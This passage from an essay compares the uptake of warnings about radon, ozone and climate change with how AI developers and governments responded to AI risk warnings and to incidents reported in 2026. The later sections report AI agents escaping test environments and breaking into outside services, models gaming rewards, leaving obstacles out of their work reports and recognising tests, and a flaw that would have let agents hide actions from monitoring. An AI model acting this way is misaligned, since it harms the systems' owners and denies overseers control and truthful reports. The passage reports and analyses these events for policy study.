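| Returned it for analysis | 13,845 | 3.6% |
| Said they had acted to reduce radon | 2,043 | 0.5% |
| Had spent money and could name the method | 1,093 | 0.3% |
| Tested again to confirm that it had worked | 376 | 0.1% |

These are rough estimates, and they leave out households that acted without buying one of the campaign's kits. But even if ten times as many households had bought kits as Doyle and colleagues assumed, only 1% of the households with high radon would have completed the last step.

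Part of the problem is the number of steps. If only half of the remaining households completed each of five steps, about 3% would complete them all. Laying a baby on its back takes one step, and the parent doesn't need a laboratory test to find out whether the baby is at risk.

Doyle and colleagues also list features of radon that make it easy to dismiss. Most families have lived with it for years without noticing any harm, much as unbelted drivers have made thousands of safe trips. The cancer radon causes takes many years to develop, and doctors cannot trace a particular case to the gas. Radon is natural, so there is no company to blame.

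### Why a stronger sense of danger was not enough

*Perceived susceptibility and self-protective behavior*, an experiment with 647 people, tested whether telling householders that a radon warning applied to them would lead more of them to order test kits. Researchers telephoned one group to say that they lived in a high-risk area, and followed up with a personal letter. These people became more likely to accept that their own homes might have high radon, but they ordered no more kits than a group that received minimal information. Yet across the whole sample, people who felt more at risk were more likely to order kits. Albarracín and colleagues describe this gap between correlations and real effects.

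Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues (1998), in *Experimental evidence for stages of health behavior change*, had more success by considering what was holding each person back. They gave 1,897 homeowners a message about the high local radon risk, help with ordering a test, both or neither. The risk message worked relatively better at getting undecided people to decide to test, while the help worked relatively better at getting people to order a kit once they had decided to test. Among people who had not already decided to test, 18.7% of those who received both ordered a kit, compared with 5.1% of a control group.

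People respond more to a high reading from their own home. In the Washington survey, 12% of testers with radon readings between 4 and 20 said they had taken action, compared with 53% of those above 50. *Using the precaution adoption process model and the health belief model* followed 527 volunteers whose homes exceeded the World Health Organization's guideline. Of the 370 who answered a follow-up survey, 176 (47.5%) had acted to lower their radon. If none of those who didn't answer acted, the share falls to 33%. Because these people had volunteered to test, the figures are weak evidence of how everyone else would respond. Arsenic results had a similar effect in Bangladesh, but there testers went to people's homes to test their wells.

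Practical help also seems to matter. Doyle and colleagues cite a study of 123 New Jersey homeowners who received free tests and advice from the state. In that study, 62% took action even at readings as low as 4 to 8.

House sales provide the clearest contrast with the Washington campaign. More than 40% of the homes bought by 303 recent buyers in Boulder County, Colorado, were tested for radon at the time of sale. Of the tested homes with readings above the EPA's level, 54% then had work done to reduce the radon. Colorado had no radon law and had not run an intensive campaign. The comparison is imperfect because home buyers may be unusually attentive, and some had received information from an estate agent or employer. But radon was no more dangerous to health in Boulder than in Washington. During a sale, the buyer can demand repairs, the seller wants to complete the deal, and both face a deadline.

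The radon case shows that a personal threat is not enough to make a warning succeed, even when testing is cheap. The threat still seems to matter, because people with very high readings acted much more often than those with moderate ones.

### Why the ozone hole caused more alarm than climate change

The ozone warning could make people afraid of getting skin cancer themselves, even though it gave them almost no selfish reason to give up hair spray. That fear may still lead them to support a law, or to do their part hoping that others will too.

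Ungar, in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), asked why the ozone hole engaged the public when climate change, another global hazard, did not. He assumed that most people know little science and have little reason to learn more. Ozone was an exception because it fitted metaphors people already knew from popular culture. Someone who has never studied chemistry can picture a shield with a hole in it. The hole also produced what Ungar calls a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate and concrete danger that affects everyday life. In his view, climate change had neither advantage.

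This explanation fits the public alarm after 1985 better than the earlier response to spray cans. Americans were cutting their use of CFCs a decade before anyone reported a hole, although they could already picture the ozone layer as a shield. How immediate the danger was is also debatable. *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times*, an essay on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, points out that the skin cancers lay in the future, as did most of the harm from climate change, but suggests that cancer seemed more real because almost everyone in rich countries knows someone who has died of it.

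Ungar was explaining public understanding and concern, which do not necessarily lead to a treaty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a different explanation of what leads to one.

### A country's interest in acting alone

*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) compares the 1987 ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 agreement that set limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States led the effort for the ozone treaty but refused to ratify Kyoto. Sunstein argues that the main reason was each treaty's expected domestic costs and benefits. The ozone figures below come from the EPA, and he compiled the Kyoto figures from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

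| Policy | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | +$3,554 billion |
| United States makes the Montreal cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | +$1,352 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion | −$313 billion |
| United States makes the Kyoto cuts alone | About zero | $325 billion | −$325 billion |

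The ozone figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars, but inflation could not explain such large differences. Most of the projected benefit from protecting the ozone layer came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA expected more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls. Kyoto's projected benefit was small because the protocol did not limit emissions from developing countries and required only modest cuts from rich ones. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that it would reduce warming by 0.03°C by 2100.

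The second row shows why a hazard can be collective for each citizen but not for the country. The United States had about 240 million people in the late 1980s. Had they shared the cuts equally, each person's share would have cost about $88 and brought Americans as a whole about $5,700 in benefits. The person making the cut would have received one 240-millionth of those benefits, or about two-thousandths of a cent. No selfish consumer would pay $88 for that, but a government that counted the benefits to all its citizens would pay $21 billion for $1,373 billion in benefits. A warning about a shared hazard may therefore succeed with a government even if it fails with consumers.

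This argument also helps explain why Britain, a CFC exporter, was reluctant to act on ozone loss but supported the Kyoto Protocol. By 1997, Britain's greenhouse gas emissions were already 5% below their 1990 level, so its 8% target was less demanding than it looked. Legal Planet similarly argues that the rich countries that released most of the CFCs also expected to suffer most from ozone loss, whereas poorer countries expected to suffer most from climate change.

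Sunstein believes that consumers mattered too. He says Americans cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half after the warnings. That is hard to reconcile with the sales figures given earlier, which suggest a fall of about a fifth by 1977. He thinks consumers responded because skin cancer was a vivid threat and they had to give up little, which overlaps with Ungar's account.

### Did the calculations drive the decisions?

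Three replies question how much these calculations explain. The most direct is *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”* by Daniel Magraw, who worked in the US government for most of the 1990s. He says that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis played a strong role in American policy on Kyoto. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation, bitter partisanship, and the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry and dislike of international law. He argues that the uncertainties about climate change, including possible disasters such as a change in ocean currents, make any such analysis meaningless.

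Sunstein partly anticipated this. He says officials did not need to know the figures, only to sense that Kyoto would cost a lot and achieve little. This makes his theory more plausible but harder to test, because almost any reluctance to ratify could be taken as evidence that officials sensed this. Magraw's experience is good evidence about Kyoto, but it does not show what drove the decision on ozone.

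Peter Orszag, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, and his colleague Terry Dinan accept that perceived costs and benefits influence governments. But they argue in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the estimates of climate damage understate the risk of catastrophe, because they convert a small chance of an enormous loss into a smaller, certain one. For example, a 2% chance of losing a quarter of the world's income becomes a certain loss of 0.5%. People who insure their houses pay more than their expected loss to avoid ruin, and Orszag and Dinan suggest that governments might see more benefit in cutting emissions if they treated it as insurance. If they are right, the American interest in climate action was larger than the table suggests, though officials may not have perceived it.

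The sociologist Reiner Grundmann disputes other accounts of the Montreal treaty on ozone. In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), he argues that the treaty came about despite the Reagan administration's long resistance. He credits a coalition of scientists and officials from the EPA, NASA, the State Department and elsewhere. American CFC makers also wanted their European competitors to face similar rules.

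Grundmann and Sunstein both rely on a history by the diplomat Richard Benedick, which contains support for both accounts. Benedick describes the resistance from the White House, but Sunstein quotes a participant from the same book who called a cost-benefit study by the president's economic advisers a "major break" in the dispute. The two accounts are compatible if the coalition forced the White House to consider strong controls and the study then helped to win the argument. However, the study cannot explain the American ban on CFC sprays, which the government issued nearly a decade earlier.

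Both sides agree that replacing CFCs turned out to be fairly cheap. Climate change differed from ozone loss in cost, imagery and effect on national interests, so comparing two treaties cannot show which difference mattered most.

### What climate messages change

Experiments can isolate the effect of a message, but not of a national interest. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one that aimed to make climate change feel closer and more personal strengthened belief in climate change the most, but only by 2.3%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policies by 2.6%, and messages meant to provoke negative emotions raised willingness to share information by 12.1%.

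The study also tested whether people would make an effort, using a tedious number-checking task in which each page a participant finished paid for the planting of a tree. None of the eleven interventions increased the number of trees, and several reduced it, perhaps because people had already spent time on the intervention. Sharing a post takes almost no effort, whereas the task took several minutes and brought the participant no material benefit. The results therefore fit the decision rule, although an online task is a limited test of what people would do at home.

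A second large trial found a similar gap between knowledge and support for action. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, told participants how widely climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The message corrected people's estimates of the agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, but strengthened their own beliefs about climate change by no more than 0.10. It did not directly increase support for public action.

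Longer programmes in people's homes have done slightly better. Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues (2019) pooled randomised trials with more than three million observations in *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action on climate change*. They found an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations, or about 5 percentage points for something that half of people already do. They found no evidence that the effects lasted after a programme ended.

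That average is close to the lower estimate for ordinary health campaigns, which warn people about dangers to themselves. If a warning needed a personal threat to succeed, the health campaigns should have done much better. But the comparison is rough, because many of the climate programmes used reminders or comparisons with neighbours as well as information, and households that save energy also lower their own bills.

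## What AI developers and governments did after warnings and incidents

Like the messages in the climate experiments, the first widely publicised warnings about advanced AI changed beliefs more than behaviour among frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk.

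No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In April, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company was not yet training GPT-4's successor, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Musk launched an AI company in July.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. The statement named no specific action, so they could agree with it without changing what their companies did.

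### The promises and orders of 2023

Policy changed more than model training did. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House they would test their models for dangers before release. In September Anthropic published a policy of pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In October President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about their largest training runs, and in November Britain held an international summit on AI safety.

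It is hard to say how much of this the warnings caused. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and tens of millions of people were using it within months. Its success alarmed the people who wrote the warnings, but it also gave politicians their own reason to act. Governments everywhere saw both ChatGPT and the warnings, so no country can serve as a comparison.

Some of these measures did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause now depended on its rivals' progress as well as its own safeguards.

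OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also dates mostly from 2023, and it did affect the company's decisions three years later. It defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. It then applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra.

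### The incidents of 2026

By then OpenAI was already dealing with a serious incident. In July it had been testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped from their test environment and broke into five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

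OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice at once. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. It later admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

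Other disclosures followed quickly. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests at another organisation. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar break-in at about the same time. OpenAI also reported further incidents in tests run by outside evaluators.

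These reports were not all independent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company's own investigation in July. Nine days after that disclosure, Anthropic had searched its records and published incidents of its own. This is the clearest example in the AI record of information changing what a company did, though Anthropic may also have worried that somebody else would find the incidents first. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of misalignment this severe, meaning behaviour this far from what its developers intended.

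### What the companies paused, and for how long

OpenAI's first response was fast. On 20 July it shut down a service that it used for training, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe these measures and the later restarts. The table also includes Anthropic's pauses and OpenAI's actions in September.

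| What the company stopped | When it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | After the July incident | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI: largest planned training run | Summer | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: some smaller experimental runs | Summer | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | After its July incidents | Resumed by 31 August under new rules |
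| Anthropic: higher-risk training tasks for unreleased models | After its July incidents | Most training resumed by 31 August, with some tasks still on hold |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Scrapped; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

OpenAI said it slowed down in the summer because of the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra's hacking ability. The incident is the only plausible cause of the 20 July shutdown, which came more than two weeks before the announcement about Astra. Either reason could explain why the largest run stayed on hold until 28 August, and nobody outside the company can say which mattered more.

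Anthropic had begun to slow some of its work before any of these incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Anthropic was responding to its own evidence, including signs that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The July incidents cannot have caused any of these changes. They happened in tests run by outside organisations, which Anthropic had largely overlooked in this work.

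OpenAI's summer repairs did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Before resuming, it cut off internet access and set teams of agents to look for ways out. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed.

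On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was dissatisfied with how well the model kept to what users had authorised and how it described its work to them. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

The new model may share part of the second fault. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. The comparison is with the model OpenAI released in September, so GPT-6.2 could still be better than the version OpenAI scrapped.

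### Costly action or convenient delay?

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly a seventh of the time that the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted every laboratory to pause. OpenAI says that the summer pause "did not halt all research", and smaller training runs continued.

The pauses were also voluntary, so the companies decided when their safeguards were good enough to continue. Outsiders have checked only part of the work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review in which two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified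 this.

Much of the work was good for business too. A company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and lost customers, and by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Better isolation also protects a company's own secrets. On this view, OpenAI would have made most of the repairs even if it cared only about profit. It also quickly resumed competing, releasing its GPT-6.2 model days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

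A more favourable reading is that the companies quickly gave up something valuable. OpenAI shut down part of its training system on the day it traced the break-in to its agents. It says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored. It also scrapped GPT-6.1 while a major rival was preparing to sell shares.

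By comparison, DuPont took 14 years after the first scientific warning to announce that it would stop making CFCs. OpenAI had an easier decision, because it was delaying a product rather than abandoning one. It also had the records of its own agents, whereas DuPont had only a theory to act on for the first decade.

Some evidence suggests that the precautions made models safer. OpenAI built a test, based on the July incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. According to the safety report that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

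To test its April clean-up more directly, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tried to escape and attack other systems. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This suggests that removing flawed tasks is worthwhile, though the company ran the experiment itself and the attacks were simulated.

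The July incident therefore led OpenAI to change its behaviour within a day, which the 2023 warnings had not done. It is much less clear that the incidents slowed AI development for longer than the pauses themselves.

### Laws that were already on their way

Comparing laws before and after the incidents would overstate how much the incidents influenced them. On 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models who break the EU's AI Act. But the EU had set that date when it passed the Act in 2024, and the Commission had proposed the original law in 2021. The warnings of 2023 are more likely to have had some influence, because negotiators were still working on the rules for general-purpose models that year, although they were also reacting to ChatGPT.

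American states had also acted before the summer. California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024, then signed a milder one, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, which takes effect in January 2027.

Congress was also working on AI legislation before July. In early June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would have blocked state AI rules for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft developed into the FRONTIER Act, which, as introduced, would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.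 The cigarette label law of the 1960s similarly combined a new duty for companies with a limit on regulators.

### What the incidents added

The incidents led people in the industry to ask for outside limits. By the end of August, many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for more coordination on the speed of AI development. Anthropic itself said the industry should adopt a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate as soon as possible.

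In late September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls and an outside auditor for each company. A company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

The bill most closely tied to the Hugging Face break-in is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. The sponsors may have been preparing the bill before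 the disclosure, since two days is very little time to write one like it.

The bill might not have covered the July break-in, which began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents outside structured testing.

More proposals followed in the autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In October, three Democratic senators introduced another bill. *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (PYMNTS, 2026) linked that bill to alarm about rogue agents and to voters' growing anxiety about AI.

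Anthropic sent Congress its own draft bill, based on a framework it had published in June. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge. The firm notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far had caused harm on that scale. The test concerns foreseeable rather than past harm, but the government would still struggle to meet it after an incident like the one in July.

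In November Democrats won both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI with data centres, which use a lot of electricity and water, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The poll therefore cannot show how many people were thinking about escaped agents.

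Trahan has since proposed a version of the FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of future incidents. Lieu wanted Congress to pass his shutdown bill by the end of the year, but in late November it was still in committee.

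## Which of the conditions hold for AI risk

OpenAI and Anthropic changed their behaviour quickly after the incidents of 2026, but within weeks they had resumed most of what they had paused. Whether warnings about AI have a more lasting effect probably depends on the same conditions that helped or hindered warnings about cigarettes, driving without seat belts, and spray cans. Which of those conditions hold depends on the AI danger in question.

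AI can harm the person using it, for example when a chatbot gives bad medical advice. People can also use it to harm others, for example by breaking into a hospital's computers. In a catastrophic loss of control, an AI system would act against its developers' wishes and nobody could stop it, which in the worst case could kill everyone. No such catastrophe has happened, and researchers disagree about whether one could.

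| Condition | Harm to users | Misuse against others | Catastrophic loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever takes the precaution benefits from it | Mostly | Rarely | Partly, but rivals can cancel the benefit |
| Cheap substitute | Often | Sometimes | For some work |
| Specific instruction | Sometimes | Partly | None that experts agree on |
| Few actors | Few companies, many users | No, once a capable model is public | Yes, for now |
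| Outsiders can check | Partly | Partly | Computer chips, more easily than models |
| Price or penalty | Lawsuits can work | Weak | Weak unless it comes before the harm |
| Deadline | No | No | Unknown date |

These entries are judgements, and the evidence for some of them is thin.

### Who bears the harm

A parent who keeps a child off a chatbot protects that child whatever other parents do, so warnings about harm to users can appeal to self-interest. Such warnings also seem to get attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the warnings of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. In a test on 1,063 people, messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about human extinction had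 the least. The paper is a preprint that argues for mobilising the public in this way, so other researchers should repeat the test.

Many people still see AI as a danger mainly to others. In an October 2026 poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Using the technology may even reassure people. In an experiment by Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024, *Rage Against the Machine?*), British adults assigned to use generative AI felt no more at risk afterwards and liked the technology better.

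Misuse often harms people who are neither the developer nor its customers. For example, a hospital that loses its records to a hacker had no say in the safeguards of the model the hacker used.

Loss of control is an unusual case because a catastrophe would kill AI developers and their families too, so the developers seem to have a much stronger selfish reason for care than the makers of CFCs had. But under the decision rule, a company's reason for care depends on how much its own precautions lower the risk, which may be very little if its rivals carry on.

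Suppose the head of an AI company owns $1 billion of its shares. If her company alone delays its next model, her shares lose $20 million, and her own chance of dying in an AI catastrophe falls by 1 in 1,000. On selfish grounds, she should delay only if she values her life at more than $20 billion. If all the companies delay together, her shares lose less because rivals don't pull ahead, say $5 million, and her risk falls by 1 in 50. She should then delay if she values her life at more than $250 million, which a billionaire might well do. The numbers are invented, but incentives like these could lead someone who sincerely fears AI to keep building it while asking for a coordinated slowdown.

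Companies' treatment of their own safety rules fits this pattern. The Korean newspaper report *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (Min, 2026) describes a July 2026 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped the limits at which they would halt development, and feared that this would push other companies to lower their standards. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that the best overall grade among nine companies was a C+, and that the institute called efforts against threats to human existence "entirely inadequate". The institute is not a neutral judge, because it campaigns for a slowdown, but seven researchers and governance experts decided the grades.

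### Safer systems and the cost of delay

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol to a clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies and financial help for poorer countries. Scientists have no such consensus on AI risk, at least on loss of control, and the availability of alternatives to AI depends on the task.

For many jobs, a narrower system would do. A program that only reads chest scans cannot break into a computer network. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes halting advanced AI development outside the control of an international body. It cites the replacement of CFCs as a precedent and says that most current AI development could continue. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan that would restrict the training of more powerful models but let people keep using existing ones, which would serve as the substitute for customers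 who are happy with today's models.

The comparison with spray cans fails where customers are paying for the dangerous feature itself. People did not buy hair spray for its CFCs, whereas a company buys an AI agent to leave it working unsupervised overnight. An agent that asks for permission at every step is safer, but somebody has to stay up to answer it.

Delay is expensive for developers as well. Suppose a company owns $100 billion of data centres that will be obsolete in five years, and uses half of their capacity for training. A six-month pause in training would waste about $5 billion of the equipment's value, unless the company could use the idle chips to serve customers. The company might also lose customers to a rival. A pause would also harm patients if it delayed a useful drug. In a September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans thought AI could lead to medical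 and scientific breakthroughs.

### No agreed precaution

Nobody has an instruction for preventing loss of control that is as short as doctors' advice to lay a baby on its back. A government that accepts the warning still has to choose between several proposals. *The Closing Window* sets out one of the more detailed plans. Governments would prohibit training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power, and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track chip production to make sure that new chips went only to those centres, and restrict research that could undermine these limits. Other proposals would let training continue under outside audits, or require developers to keep the ability to shut a model down.

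Voters are also divided over who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten favoured a careful approach, but 28% chose the technology industry as overseer, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

The ozone treaties suggest that countries can begin to cooperate before they agree on a precaution. As *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) explains, the Vienna Convention of 1985 mainly committed its members to research and left specific restrictions to later agreements. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Both treaties let members withdraw after four years, and none has done so. But negotiators in Vienna already knew which chemicals they suspected and could count them by the tonne. Computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI, though an imperfect one, because better methods can produce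 a more capable model from the same number of chips.

### How many companies and countries must act

Few companies can train the most capable models, which is probably the most favourable condition for a warning about loss of control. The Future of Life Institute lists nine leading developers, whereas a seat belt campaign has to reach every driver. A government can also act quickly against one company. According to NDTV, the American government stopped Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners in June 2026 and lifted the restriction about two weeks later.

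The number of actors grows when companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. These models tend to catch up with the best closed ones within months, and nobody can recall them. At least four of the nine companies on the institute's list release such models. A safeguard at OpenAI therefore delays a determined criminal only until a comparable open model appears. For loss of control, governments still have some time because few companies are at the frontier, but a rule that covered only today's leaders would soon miss companies that catch up.

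Countries have to act too, and researchers often look to nuclear treaties for guidance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this work and reports several objections to the comparison, including that AI develops faster than institutions can respond and that private companies play a much larger part in AI.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a mathematical game to model when two rival powers could sustain a voluntary pause. Both countries gain if both hold back, because the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development fall, but a country that holds back alone may lose its technological lead. The agreement therefore lasts only while each side could respond in time to a secret advance by the other. If monitoring cost half as much as the model's standard assumption, cooperation could last through month 31.8, little more than half of the five-year pause proposed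 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If monitoring cost twice as much as that assumption, cooperation could not start. The exact month depends on assumed payoffs that nobody can measure, but the result is a good reason to invest in cheaper monitoring before any negotiation.

A fund that helped poorer countries replace CFCs solved part of this problem for ozone, and *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), a blog post, says it did more than any other part of the treaty. A similar fund would do little for the United States and China, because neither is short of money for AI and each fears falling behind the other.

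### What outsiders can check

A large data centre is hard to hide because it fills big buildings and uses a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips inside, but finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *The Closing Window* notes that if a dangerous model already existed, inspectors would also have to monitor its everyday use, either by detecting forbidden tasks or by verifying that the chips ran only approved models. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of past security agreements, says that researchers have yet to develop robust verification methods.

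A company can report an incident only after noticing it and recognising it as its own, which took OpenAI several days in July 2026. Audits can be more thorough, but only to the extent that the company gives auditors access.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers a test of whether publicity alone makes AI companies more open. Its researchers score developers each year on 100 items, such as whether they reveal their training data or report security incidents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the average scores.

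| Year | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| 2025 | 41 |

The rise in 2024 looks like a success for disclosure. The researchers had begun asking companies to submit reports, and companies scored in both years revealed new information on an average of 16.6 items. Scores fell in 2025 partly because the researchers rewrote many of the questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. The added companies don't explain the whole fall, because companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 also lost points. Amazon lost 2, OpenAI 14 and Mistral 37. Harder questions may account for much of that, but some companies also stopped publishing facts they had revealed before. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

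Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher on transparency than those that sell to consumers, and IBM reached 95. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the subjects where companies disclose least.

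Trans fat labels worked better partly because the number on the packet measured the hazard itself. The index measures openness, so a company could score 95 even if its model were dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends more transparency about companies' internal risk assessments but warns that transparency alone is insufficient, because cigarette makers distorted public understanding even when the evidence was available.

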